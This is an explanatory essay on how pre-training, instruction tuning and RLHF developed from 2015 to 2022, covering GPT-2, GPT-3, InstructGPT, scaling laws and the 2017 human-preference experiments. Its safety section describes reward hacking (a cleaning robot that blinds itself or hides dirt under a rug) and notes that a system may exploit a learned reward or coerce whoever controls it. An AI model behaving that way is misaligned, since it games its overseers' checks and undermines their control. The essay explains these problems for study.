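# The pre-training, instruction tuning and RLHF recipe for language models: where it came from and what it was meant to do

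## What are the three stages, and what does each change?

ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and most other chat assistants are language models, which are neural networks that assign a probability to each possible next piece of text, given the text so far. Their developers follow a common recipe with three stages. They first train a network to predict the text in a very large body of writing (pre-training). They then train it on instructions paired with good responses (instruction tuning), and finally on people's judgements of its own responses (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). The stages came out of separate lines of research, and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, combined them between 2019 and 2022. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting family of models, InstructGPT.

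InstructGPT began as GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had pre-trained two years earlier. The largest version of GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, or weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Training changes these weights. They stay fixed when people use the model, and only the prompt (the text the user supplies) varies.

### One prompt, before and after

Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 and InstructGPT in French to write a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece. Instead of a story, GPT-3 returned three more requests, none of which mentioned a frog. They asked for stories about a child who wants to know everything about the games of the gods, a young man's adventure in a distant era, and a child whose imaginary friend lets him travel through time. InstructGPT wrote the story. Its frog, lost and exhausted, looks for transport, jumps into a time machine,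 comes out under a starry sky and sets off through the sloping streets of the ancient city.

GPT-3's French was fine, and its output makes sense as a continuation of some document. Jan Leike, who co-led the InstructGPT team, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that the base model predicts how the text would continue if it appeared on a random webpage. He gave the example of a request to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, to which GPT-3 might respond with the theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. A page with one writing exercise plausibly has several, so a list of exercises is a reasonable prediction.

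The researchers chose the frog prompt and their other examples to show the contrast, but they did not select among the outputs, and they gave GPT-3 no introductory text to steer it. Another prompt asks what a list in some code is for. GPT-3 responded with four multiple-choice options, though it did answer the question about half the time. The examples therefore show a difference in default behaviour, since GPT-3 could often do such tasks if the user worded the prompt carefully.

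### Pre-training

Before training starts, a program cuts the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. At every position in the text the network outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary, and the program looks up the probability that the network gave to the token that really came next. The loss, which is the number that training tries to make small, adds these up over the text:

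loss = −Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and the bar means "given". A position adds about 0.7 to the loss if the network gave the true next token a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if it gave it a probability of 0.01. The program shifts the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then moves on to the next batch of text.

Pre-training can use enormous amounts of text because nobody has to label it. The correct answer for each prediction is the word that comes next in the text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) described GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, as a model trained simply to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of Internet text.

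Pre-training produces a base model. To generate text, a program gives the model a prompt, draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it, and repeats. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can produce an answer one time and a list of exam options the next. Pre-training applies the same loss to requests as to any other text, so it doesn't specifically train the model to favour answers over other likely continuations.

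This persists in larger models. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) prompted the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had also gone through the later stages, gave only his name and dates in office.

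### Supervised fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means further training that starts from a model's existing weights. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), each training example pairs an input with the output the developers want. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, called labellers, to write such outputs. Ouyang and colleagues give the example instruction "Write a story about a wise frog". The labeller had to work out what the user wanted and then write the story. The instruction and story together made one demonstration.

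Instruction tuning hardly changes the training objective. Lambert notes that developers keep the next-token loss from pre-training but usually leave out the prompt's tokens, so that the model learns to predict responses and not requests. The training text is new, and in every document a response follows a request. With enough of these documents, a response becomes the likely continuation of a request, so the base model becomes one that responds by default.

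Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning on many tasks phrased as instructions, in the hope that the model will also follow instructions not in the data. The French frog prompt tests this, since more than 96% of InstructGPT's training data was in English. The approach partly worked, but Ouyang and colleagues also saw InstructGPT reply in English to many requests in other languages.

Demonstrations are limited in a way that matters for the next stage, because each one gives the model only a single response to imitate, token by token. A labeller's frog story contains no information about which of two other frog stories is better, or what a bad one looks like.

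### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and reward instead of by example. Lambert illustrates it with a thermostat that must keep a room at 70°F. The current temperature is the state, and switching the heater on or off is the action. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that picks an action for each state. At first the policy switches the heater on and off at random, and over many trials the learning algorithm changes it to collect more reward.

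For a language model, the prompt takes the place of the temperature, and a complete response takes the place of the flick of the switch. The policy is the language model itself, since it gives every possible response a probability. Unlike the thermostat, the language model has no later moves to plan for, because each trial consists of one prompt, one response and one reward. It also starts out competent, because it already has the weights from the earlier stages.

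The reward is the hard part, because no instrument measures the quality of a story and people are too slow to score every attempt that a training run produces. The researchers therefore built a substitute, called a reward model. Labellers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. The researchers then took a copy of the fine-tuned model, replaced its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and trained it to score the preferred response in each pair above the other. The reward model only predicts what the labellers would like, and users never see its output.

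Once the reward model is in place, the reinforcement learning can run on prompts alone, without labellers. The fine-tuned model produces a response to each prompt, and the reward model scores it. The proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more probable, with a penalty (the KL penalty) for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model. Developers release the resulting model.

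Lambert distinguishes RLHF from supervised fine-tuning by what each update responds to. Fine-tuning works on the next token of one given answer, whereas RLHF works on whole responses and also makes some of them less likely. We can't tell which stage changed the output for the frog prompt, because Ouyang and colleagues print only the outputs of GPT-3 and the final model. Demonstrations alone might have been enough to turn the list into a story. Over their full set of test prompts, the labellers' ratings rose after supervised fine-tuning and again after reinforcement learning, which is evidence that both stages had an effect on average.

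Pre-training uses far more computation than the two later stages. Pre-training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day. For the 175-billion-parameter model, supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI's public announcement of InstructGPT, put the later training at less than 2% of the compute and data of pre-training.

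### Two ways of counting to three

"The three stages" can mean the whole training of a model, which consists of pre-training, instruction tuning and RLHF. It can also mean the three steps that Ouyang and colleagues describe in the InstructGPT paper, all of which come after pre-training. Using "stage" for the first list and "step" for the second helps avoid confusion.

| What the developers do | Stage of the whole training | InstructGPT step |
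|---|---|---|
| Train a network to predict web text | 1, pre-training | None (GPT-3 already existed) |
| Fine-tune it on demonstrations | 2, instruction tuning | 1 |
| Fit a reward model to rankings | 3, RLHF | 2 |
| Train the model against the reward model | 3, RLHF | 3 |

The meaning of "RLHF" varies in the same way. In its announcement, OpenAI used the term for everything done to GPT-3 after pre-training, including the training on demonstrations. Lambert's "RLHF in three steps" likewise begins with a model that can follow users' questions. In the narrower sense used in the table, RLHF starts with the rankings.

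Developers can repeat steps in either list rather than going through them once in a strict order. Ouyang and colleagues note that steps 2 and 3 can repeat. Labellers rank responses from the newest model, and the researchers use those rankings to fit a new reward model and train again. Lambert says that by 2026 the leading models go through many rounds. Developers have also added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the reward comes from a check such as whether a mathematical answer is correct.

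Older papers use another set of three stages. ULMFiT, described in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification* (2018), starts with pre-training on general text, continues the language-model training on text from the task at hand, and ends by training a classifier to sort texts into categories. For some years, "fine-tuning" had this narrower sense of adapting a model to a particular task. In *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning* (2015), Dai and Le had used next-word prediction to prepare networks that would label film reviews as positive or negative. The first GPT, which Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues introduced in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, still relied on separate fine-tuning for each task, whereas instruction tuning aims at one model for all of them.

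### From 2015 to 2022

The dates show how the strands ran side by side before OpenAI combined them.

| Date | Milestone | Strand |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Dai and Le use next-word prediction as a "pretraining" step for text classifiers | Pre-training |
| 2017 | Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind train simulated robots and Atari players on human preferences | RLHF |
| 2017 | OpenAI researchers publish the PPO algorithm | RLHF |
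| January 2018 | ULMFiT adapts one pre-trained language model to many classification tasks | Pre-training |
| June 2018 | Radford and colleagues at OpenAI present the first GPT | Pre-training |
| February 2019 | OpenAI announces GPT-2 | Pre-training |
| 2019 | OpenAI researchers apply RLHF to a language model, for continuing text in a given style and for summaries | RLHF |
| 2020 | OpenAI presents GPT-3 | Pre-training |
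| 2020 | OpenAI researchers apply RLHF to summarisation again, in the form that InstructGPT later follows | RLHF |
| 2021 | FLAN and T0 recast public language datasets as instructions | Instruction tuning |
| January 2022 | OpenAI makes InstructGPT the default in its API, the interface through which customers' software calls its models | All three |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | All three |

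OpenAI said in its announcement of ChatGPT, which Lambert quotes, that it used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with slight differences in how it collected the data.

### Aims, recollections and effects

The question "what was RLHF for?" can mean several things, and people arguing about the recipe often switch between them. One meaning is the aim the designers stated at the time. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they wanted models to act as the user intends, which they called alignment, and to be helpful, honest and harmless. In January 2022 OpenAI said that a key motivation was to make models more helpful and truthful, and less harmful and biased.

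Interviews and essays from years later may include motives that the designers left out of their papers. But by then the designers knew how things had turned out, and after ChatGPT they had reputations and companies to defend. When a later recollection conflicts with a document from the time, the document therefore carries more weight.

The measured effect of a stage is what experiments show it does, which may differ from what it was meant to do. Reducing bias was one of the stated motivations for InstructGPT, yet Ouyang and colleagues found no significant improvement over GPT-3 on their two tests of bias. A stage can also turn out to have uses beyond its original purpose. Dai and Le proposed pre-training as a way to make text classifiers train more stably and generalise better, and other people later made it the foundation of the chat assistant.

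## What was pre-training meant to achieve?

Labelled text is expensive. To teach a network to tell a favourable film review from a hostile one, people have to read thousands of reviews and mark each as positive or negative, and the labels are of little use for any other task. Unlabelled text costs almost nothing. The researchers who first pre-trained networks on next-word prediction wanted to use unlabelled text to reduce the number of labels they needed. By 2020 OpenAI hoped to do without task-specific labels altogether. Some of its researchers also wanted larger models so that they would have one capable enough to train on human feedback.

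### Getting by with fewer labels

Dai and Le, researchers at Google, wanted to "use unlabeled data to improve sequence learning". Their networks were LSTMs, which read a text one word at a time and keep a running summary of it. LSTMs were hard to train on long documents, because a small change to the network's size could make training fail. Dai and Le therefore pre-trained the network before training it as a classifier.

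They tested this on IMDb film reviews, with 25,000 labelled and 50,000 unlabelled reviews for training. An LSTM that started from random weights got 13.5% of the test reviews wrong, even after tuning. One first trained to predict the next word got 7.64% wrong according to their results table, although their text gives 8.98%.

Dai and Le preferred the sequence autoencoder to next-word prediction. In this method, the network reads a whole document and then reproduces it from its own summary. This brought the error down to 7.24%, slightly better than the previous record of 7.42%. They suggested that predicting the next word might teach a network only about the next few words. Their best evidence that unlabelled text can stand in for labels also came from the autoencoder. On a smaller set of reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, accuracy rose from 79.7% to 83.3% when the network had been pre-trained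 on 7.9 million Amazon film reviews. Pre-training with next-word prediction, without the Amazon reviews, gave slightly worse results than no pre-training.

Three years later Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder wanted a text equivalent of ImageNet, the large collection of labelled photographs on which vision researchers pre-trained their networks before adapting them to other tasks. *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification* describes their method, ULMFiT, as "akin to fine-tuning ImageNet models". They blamed earlier failures on the fine-tuning, because a network fine-tuned on a small dataset soon lost what it had learned before. To prevent this, they unfroze the network one layer at a time, starting with the last, and made smaller changes to the lower layers.

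Howard and Ruder pre-trained ULMFiT on 28,595 Wikipedia articles, about 103 million words. With 100 labelled IMDb reviews, it then matched a network trained from scratch on 1,000. When they also trained it on 50,000 unlabelled reviews, it matched one trained from scratch on 10,000. Pre-training helped more when labels were scarce. It cut the error rate from 10.67% to 5.69% on a set of about 5,500 questions, but only from 5.52% to 5.38% on 120,000 news articles.

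The first GPT paper starts from the same shortage of labeled data. Radford and colleagues wanted "a universal representation that transfers with little adaptation" to many tasks. They replaced the LSTM with a transformer, which can directly use any earlier word within a fixed window instead of relying on a running summary. They trained it on more than 7,000 unpublished books, which contain long stretches of continuous text. They rewrote every task as a single string of tokens. To test whether one sentence follows from another, for example, they joined the two with a separator. The same network could then handle each task with only a new final layer and a few separator tokens added.

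The first GPT model set new records on 9 of 12 datasets. To find out how much of this came from pre-training, Radford and colleagues trained the same transformer on the labelled data alone. Its average score over eight tasks dropped from 74.7 to 59.9. A pre-trained LSTM, an older type of network, averaged 69.1, so on these tasks pre-training mattered more than the new architecture.

A smaller experiment in the same paper used no fine-tuning. Radford and colleagues added the word "very" to the end of a film review and checked whether the model gave a higher probability to "positive" or "negative" as the next word. Methods like this worked better the longer the model had been pre-trained. They hypothesized that a model learns to do such tasks because doing them helps it predict text.

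### Doing without task training

That hypothesis became the main subject of the GPT-2 paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019). Radford, Wu and colleagues complained that machine learning was producing narrow experts. They wanted "more general systems which can perform many tasks", eventually without anyone having to label a dataset for each task. One alternative was to train on many labelled tasks at once, but the two most ambitious attempts had combined only 10 and 17 tasks. They thought good generalisation might take hundreds or thousands.

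Their argument for using plain text instead starts from what a general system has to compute. A system for one task estimates

P(output | input)

whereas a system for many tasks has to estimate

P(output | input, task)

because the same English sentence may need a translation in one case and a summary in another. Ordinary language can state the task as well as the input, and web pages already contain examples. The GPT-2 paper lists passages in which a writer quotes a French sentence and then gives its meaning in English. To predict the words after "which translates as", a model has to translate.

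In principle, a model could learn to do tasks from predicting text alone. The loss on a text includes the loss on any answers in it, so a model that predicted all the text as well as possible would also predict the answers as well as possible. It was unclear whether real training would get close to that point. In early experiments, large models did learn tasks this way, but much more slowly than with labelled examples.

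The researchers collected pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to, keeping those whose links had earned at least three points from other users. This gave slightly over 8 million documents. They did not pick text to suit particular tests because they did not want to assume which tasks the model would have to perform.

One test was CoQA, a set of conversational questions about passages of text. The researchers gave GPT-2 a passage and its questions and let it continue the text. It scored 55 on F1, a measure out of 100 of how far the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one. Three of four baseline systems did no better, although they had trained on more than 127,000 examples and GPT-2 had no training on the task. That result is striking, but the baselines were not the best systems available. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that GPT-2 was still far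 from the state of the art on tasks like question answering and translation.

The results by model size mattered more for later work. The team trained four versions, which differed mainly in number of parameters, and tested them without further training. In the first test below, the model had to predict the last word of a passage, and in the second it had to choose a missing name from ten options.

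| Parameters | Last word correct (LAMBADA) | Missing name correct (Children's Book Test) |
|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 46.0% | 83.4% |
| 345 million | 55.5% | 87.1% |
| 762 million | 60.1% | 88.0% |
| 1,542 million | 63.2% | 89.1% |

The gains continued, though they shrank, and even the largest model still underfit its training text, meaning it could have learned more from that text. OpenAI predicted in the announcement that more computation and data would improve performance further.

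GPT-3, more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2, was a test of that prediction. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reported that scaling up "greatly improves task-agnostic, few-shot performance". "Few-shot" means that the user puts some worked examples in the prompt, typically 10 to 100, followed by the new case, and the model's weights don't change. The researchers wanted to remove the need for a new dataset and fine-tuning for every task, and noted that people can usually pick up a language task from a brief instruction or a few examples.

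Prompting spared people the work of fine-tuning, but it did not always match the accuracy. On CoQA, GPT-3 scored 81.5 with no examples in the prompt, 84.0 with one and 85.0 with several. GPT-2 had scored 55, and the best fine-tuned system 90.7. The gap between prompting and fine-tuning was much wider on some tests, such as a set of high-school English exams, where GPT-3 answered 46.8% of the questions correctly with examples in the prompt. The first GPT, with roughly 1,500 times fewer parameters, had scored 57.4% on the same exams after fine-tuning.

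### Why larger models became a plan

A table with four model sizes suggests a trend, but it is weak grounds for an expensive training run. In January 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which turned the trend into a formula. They trained many models of different sizes on different amounts of text and measured the average loss per token on text that the models had not seen. As long as neither text nor computation was in short supply, the loss fell as a power of the number of parameters, N:

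loss ≈ (N₀ / N)^0.076

Here N₀ is a constant fitted to the researchers' measurements. Multiplying the number of parameters by ten multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84, whatever the model's starting size. The loss followed the same kind of curve for the amount of training text, with an exponent of about 0.095, and for the amount of computation, with an exponent of about 0.05. Each relation is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes.

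The exponents are small, so each further improvement requires far more parameters, text and computation than the last. GPT-3 has about 113 times as many parameters as GPT-2, and the formula predicts that this lowers the loss by about 30%, if text and computation also increase enough. But the improvement is predictable, so a laboratory could train a series of small models and extrapolate from their losses to estimate the loss of a far larger model before paying to train it. Kaplan and colleagues also concluded that most of a bigger budget should go on a larger model and relatively little on more text. DeepMind researchers revised that advice in 2022 in favour of more text, but OpenAI had only the earlier advice when it built GPT-3.

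The formula predicts a model's loss, but not what the model will be able to do. Dario Amodei, who helped lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 and is now chief executive of Anthropic, discussed this difference in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that researchers could sometimes predict the loss to several significant figures, but that specific abilities such as arithmetic might appear abruptly. He compared this to the weather, whose averages are much easier to forecast than any one day. He also said that nobody had a satisfying explanation of why the loss falls so smoothly. He tentatively guessed that language contains a few common patterns and a long tail of rarer ones, and that each increase in scale captures more of the tail.

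Larger models cost more money, and OpenAI's stated reason for wanting powerful systems was its mission. In its Charter of April 2018, two months before the first GPT, OpenAI committed to ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It said OpenAI would try to build safe AGI itself, but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to do so. OpenAI expected to need substantial resources, and believed it had to be at the leading edge of AI capabilities because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

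The Charter does not mention language models. OpenAI was also spending money on robotics and on a system that played the video game Dota 2, and the mission suits those projects equally well. The mission can explain why OpenAI was willing to spend heavily on AI, but not why so much of the money went into predicting text. OpenAI cited the Charter in the GPT-2 announcement to explain why it was withholding the full model. It quoted a prediction from the Charter that safety and security concerns "will reduce our traditional publishing in the future".

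### Scaling up for the sake of human feedback

The papers on GPT-2 and GPT-3 present scaling as a way to make models do more tasks with less labelled data. Several people who worked on them later described another motive. In a recorded conversation among Anthropic's founders about their years at OpenAI, which Anthropic published in 2024, Amodei said that RLHF was "the whole reason for scaling these models up", because the earlier models "weren't smart enough to do RLHF on top of".

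A model that becomes incoherent after two sentences can learn little from people's choices between its outputs beyond how to stay coherent. To learn about honesty or kindness from those choices, it has to be able to produce answers that differ in those respects.

One of the founders had just given a related reason for working on language. They recalled that people at the time feared a powerful AI would not understand human values or even be able to communicate with us. A language model would have to pick up much of people's unspoken knowledge. Another founder then added that the scaling work had belonged to the safety team Amodei started at OpenAI, partly because the team wanted to forecast AI trends. The team hoped good forecasts would make people take both it and safety seriously. Amodei agreed. On this account, the scaling laws were useful as a warning as well as a plan, since anyone who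 extended the trend line could see how capable later models might become.

These are recollections from about five years after the events, but there is earlier evidence for the part about RLHF. In 2019, before Anthropic or ChatGPT existed, Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao that his group wanted "a language model that humans can give feedback on and interact with", one strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences. Hao quotes the interview in *Empire of AI* (2025), her book on OpenAI. She writes that his researchers had used human feedback to teach a simulated figure to do backflips, and that he wanted to move on from such toy problems. GPT-1 was too limited, so he joined forces with Alec Radford, the lead author of the first two GPT papers. Radford gathered a larger and more varied dataset, while Amodei and other safety researchers trained progressively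 larger models.

What the researchers did next also fits, as OpenAI began training GPT-2 on human preferences in the same year.

Radford's papers describe the project differently. The first GPT grew out of his interest in what a network learns from unlabelled text, and at the start of the GPT-2 paper, Radford and colleagues motivate the work by the goal of general systems and the cost of labelling. Amodei, one of the paper's two senior authors, also signed the OpenAI announcement, which lists writing assistants and better dialogue agents among the likely uses and discusses fake news and spam at length, but does not mention human feedback. This is some evidence against the claim that RLHF was the whole reason, but it is not strong. A machine learning paper normally justifies the experiments in it, and GPT-2's tested whether the model could do tasks it had not been trained for. Two leaders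 of a project can also want the same model for different purposes.

Amodei's other interviews are harder to reconcile with "the whole reason". He gave Patel a reason to expect capable models that had nothing to do with feedback. He said he came to believe in scaling between 2014 and 2017, starting with speech recognition at the Chinese company Baidu, where networks kept improving as he added layers and data. Radford's work on the first GPT then convinced him about language in particular. A model that could predict text well needed only a little fine-tuning to do many other tasks, so it was "halfway to everywhere".

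Amodei told Fortune (2023) that the group that left OpenAI to found Anthropic believed that models would keep getting better with more computation, with almost no end in sight, and that scaling alone was not enough. These beliefs fit together because, as he explained to Patel, predicting text teaches a model about facts and leaves open what it should value. Someone who held both beliefs would want a large model and also want to train it further, though someone could hold the first without caring about RLHF.

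The RLHF motive also explains GPT-2 better than GPT-3. By Hao's account, GPT-2 led Amodei to see larger language models as perhaps the fastest path to AGI, though probably not sufficient by themselves. He argued that OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible but delay releasing the result, to gain a lead over less careful competitors. He wanted to use all ten thousand Nvidia chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer, when a training run on a few dozen chips was considered large. The other leaders had their own reasons for scaling up. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted to test his belief in scaling transformers. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, wanted to raise the company's profile, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, wanted to make the most ambitious attempt possible.

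Pre-training a larger language model also helped OpenAI raise money, well before anyone had trained GPT-3 on human feedback. Hao reports that Bill Gates was the last holdout at Microsoft over a proposed investment in OpenAI, and that he wanted an AI that could read books and answer questions about them. In April 2019 a small group of OpenAI researchers showed him an enlarged GPT-2, and he softened enough for the deal to go ahead.

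Anthropic's founders have a stake in how this history is told. Their company builds some of the most powerful models in the world and argues that doing so helps make AI safe, an argument that would look stronger if scaling began as safety work. OpenAI has an interest in its own version of events, and people who were there dispute that version too. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports a disagreement over why OpenAI held back GPT-2. The company attributed its caution to an old assumption that AGI would arrive in a sudden leap. Miles Brundage, who took part in the release discussions, replied that none of the caution rested on that assumption. The 2019 announcement supports him, since it gives malicious use as the reason and doesn't mention a sudden leap.

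Amodei probably wanted a stronger model to train with RLHF when his group scaled up GPT-2. The main support for this is his 2019 interview with Hao, the source closest to the events. The interview is evidence about Amodei and his safety researchers, not about Radford, Altman or the company as a whole. The claim that RLHF was the whole reason rests on a single remark from 2024, and it contradicts what Amodei told Patel about how he came to believe in scaling.

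## Why did researchers start training systems on human preferences?

The technique Amodei wanted to apply to GPT-2 was about two years old. Researchers had developed it, using simulated robots and Atari games, to train systems to pursue goals that people can recognise but cannot write down.

Reinforcement learning needs a reward. In a video game, the score can be the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) contrasted this with training a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg. A program would have to compute the reward from the robot's sensors, and it isn't clear how to define a well-scrambled egg in terms of camera pixels and joint angles. A designer could use a simpler measure that roughly fits, but training would then favour whatever behaviour scores highest on it, even if nobody would want that behaviour.

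People can demonstrate a task for a system to imitate, but only if they can do the task themselves. They can't demonstrate how to control a machine that has many joints and a body nothing like ours. They also can't score every attempt, because these systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice.

### Earlier attempts

Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell proposed in 2000, infers a reward that would explain a set of demonstrations. The system can then pursue that reward in its own way and perhaps outdo the demonstrator. However, the method still needs demonstrations and has to separate what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it. Paul Christiano, the lead author of the 2017 paper, said in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan that no data cleanly separates a person's limitations from their values, so the answer depends on the researcher's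 assumptions.

Brad Knox and Peter Stone took a more direct approach in 2009 with TAMER. A person watched the system and expressed approval or disapproval, and a model learned to predict those signals. As Christiano and colleagues noted, TAMER was used in much simpler settings, where a system could learn the desired behaviour fairly quickly.

Other researchers asked for comparisons instead of scores. Between 2011 and 2014, Riad Akrour and colleagues learned rewards from preferences between whole runs of a task. Their continuous tasks had only four degrees of freedom, and they hand-coded the features the reward depended on. In 2012, Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli used comparisons of short segments of runs, but the comparisons came from a statistical model rather than from people.

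Most parts of the 2017 method therefore already existed. Christiano and colleagues said their main contribution was making it work with deep neural networks on much more complex behaviour, using a practical amount of human time.

### The safety concern

A year earlier, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, had given a reason to want such a method. They wrote about accidents, by which they meant unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. Much of the public discussion concerned superintelligent machines with the wrong objective. They thought it more productive to study practical problems in existing techniques, and listed five, using an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

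- **Side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- **Reward hacking:** it earns its reward for seeing no mess, so it switches off its vision.
- **Scalable oversight:** it should treat a stray phone differently from a stray sweet wrapper, but can only occasionally ask whether anyone has lost something.
- **Safe exploration:** while trying out ways to mop, it puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
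- **Distributional shift:** it applies what it learned in an office to a factory floor, where the same methods are dangerous.

Preference training mainly addresses scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a system when its work takes too long to check thoroughly every time. For example, the designers of an office-cleaning robot may know they want the user to be happy with the office after inspecting it for several hours. They can't do that inspection for every training attempt, so they use quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible. A robot can pass that check by pushing the dirt under the rug.

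Amodei and colleagues suggested several remedies, including a model that learns to predict the time-consuming judgement from a small number of examples, so that the robot could train mostly on the predictions. They proposed trying this kind of learning first on very simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, then on Atari games, and then on something like robot locomotion, with a person supplying the rewards. The 2017 experiments follow this outline closely, and Christiano and Amodei worked on both papers.

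They also wrote that an effective method would probably be useful for reinforcement learning whatever its relevance to safety, so the ordinary uses of preference training did not surprise the people who developed it. They anticipated its main weakness too, warning in the same paper that a system may find and exploit errors in a learned reward, and that it has an incentive to coerce or harm a person who controls that reward.

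### How the 2017 method works

Christiano and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, wanted a solution that met four requirements:

1. It should work for tasks where people can only recognise the desired behaviour, not necessarily demonstrate it.
2. People without expertise should be able to teach the system.
3. It should scale to large problems.
4. It should be economical with people's feedback.

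Their method trains a policy and a reward model, each a neural network, through three processes that run at the same time:

1. The policy acts in the game or simulation. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more of the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. A program takes pairs of short clips from this behaviour and sends them to a person, who picks the better one, calls it a tie, or answers "can't tell".
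3. Supervised learning adjusts the reward model to fit the answers collected so far.

The first process then uses the new reward model to update the policy, and people compare clips of the new behaviour, each one to two seconds long. Contractors had instructions to choose the clip "in which better things happen" and to ignore how the system had got into its situation.

The researchers asked people for comparisons instead of scores because people gave comparisons more consistently. They used clips because single frames carried too little information, and raters needed some time just to understand a scene. A longer clip provided more information in total but less per frame, so the researchers looked for the shortest length at which raters no longer spent most of their time working out what was going on.

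To learn from comparisons, the reward model has to turn its numbers into predictions about people's choices. The researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. Let R₁ be the sum of the predicted rewards over the first clip, and R₂ the same sum for the second. The predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

P(1 ≻ 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Suppose the model gives the first clip a total of 3 and the second a total of 2. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(3) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73, so the model predicts that a person will choose the first clip about 73% of the time. Totals of 103 and 102 would give the same answer, because only the difference matters. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%. Elo ratings in chess work on the same principle, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting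 how often one beats the other.

Training makes the following loss as small as possible over all the comparisons:

loss = −Σ [μ₁ log P(1 ≻ 2) + μ₂ log P(2 ≻ 1)]

Here μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0 if the person chose clip 1, and the reverse if they chose clip 2. A tie makes both 0.5, and the researchers discarded the "can't tell" answers. In the example, choosing clip 1 adds about 0.31 to the loss, and choosing clip 2 adds about 1.31. The larger loss from the unexpected choice leads to a larger adjustment to the reward model, raising its estimate for clip 2 and lowering its estimate for clip 1.

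People also sometimes press the wrong button, even when the right answer is obvious, so the researchers assumed that 10% of answers were random. This correction lowers the 73% in the example to about 71% and limits every prediction to at most 95%.

The researchers trained three reward models, each on a different random sample of the comparisons, and averaged their normalised outputs to get the reward. They also used this ensemble to choose which pairs of clips people would compare. The program drew ten times as many pairs as it needed, had each model predict the person's choice, and sent out the pairs on which the predictions differed most. This was meant to focus people's time where the reward was most uncertain. The researchers acknowledged that this approach was crude, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

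### What the systems learned

Most of the experiments used tasks that already had a reward, which the researchers hid from the system and used to measure its progress. They also compared human answers with those from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop to the right, systems trained on 700 human comparisons nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Systems trained on 1,400 synthetic comparisons did slightly better than those trained with the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward was also higher for behaviour that usually leads to success. On the Ant task, which used a four-legged robot, human comparisons worked much better than synthetic ones, apparently because people had been told to prefer a robot that stood upright. However, the human results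 come from a single run per task, and one of the researchers gave the feedback on two of the tasks.

The results on seven Atari games were more mixed. The researchers blacked out the score and collected 5,500 human comparisons for each game. On most games, these worked about as well as the same number of synthetic comparisons, or slightly worse. Synthetic comparisons came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong but never matched it on Space Invaders or Breakout. With human feedback, the system failed to get past the first level of Q*bert, possibly because short clips of that game are hard to judge. Human feedback did better than the true reward in the racing game Enduro. The game rewards players for passing other cars, which an untrained system rarely does by chance, but people also rewarded progress towards passing them.

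The backflip was a more direct test of the method's purpose because no one had a reward function for it. The researchers answered 900 comparisons in less than an hour, and the hopping robot learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time. They also taught a two-legged robot to move forward on one leg and an Enduro car to keep level with other traffic. These results are good evidence for the first requirement but weaker evidence for the second, because the researchers gave the feedback themselves.

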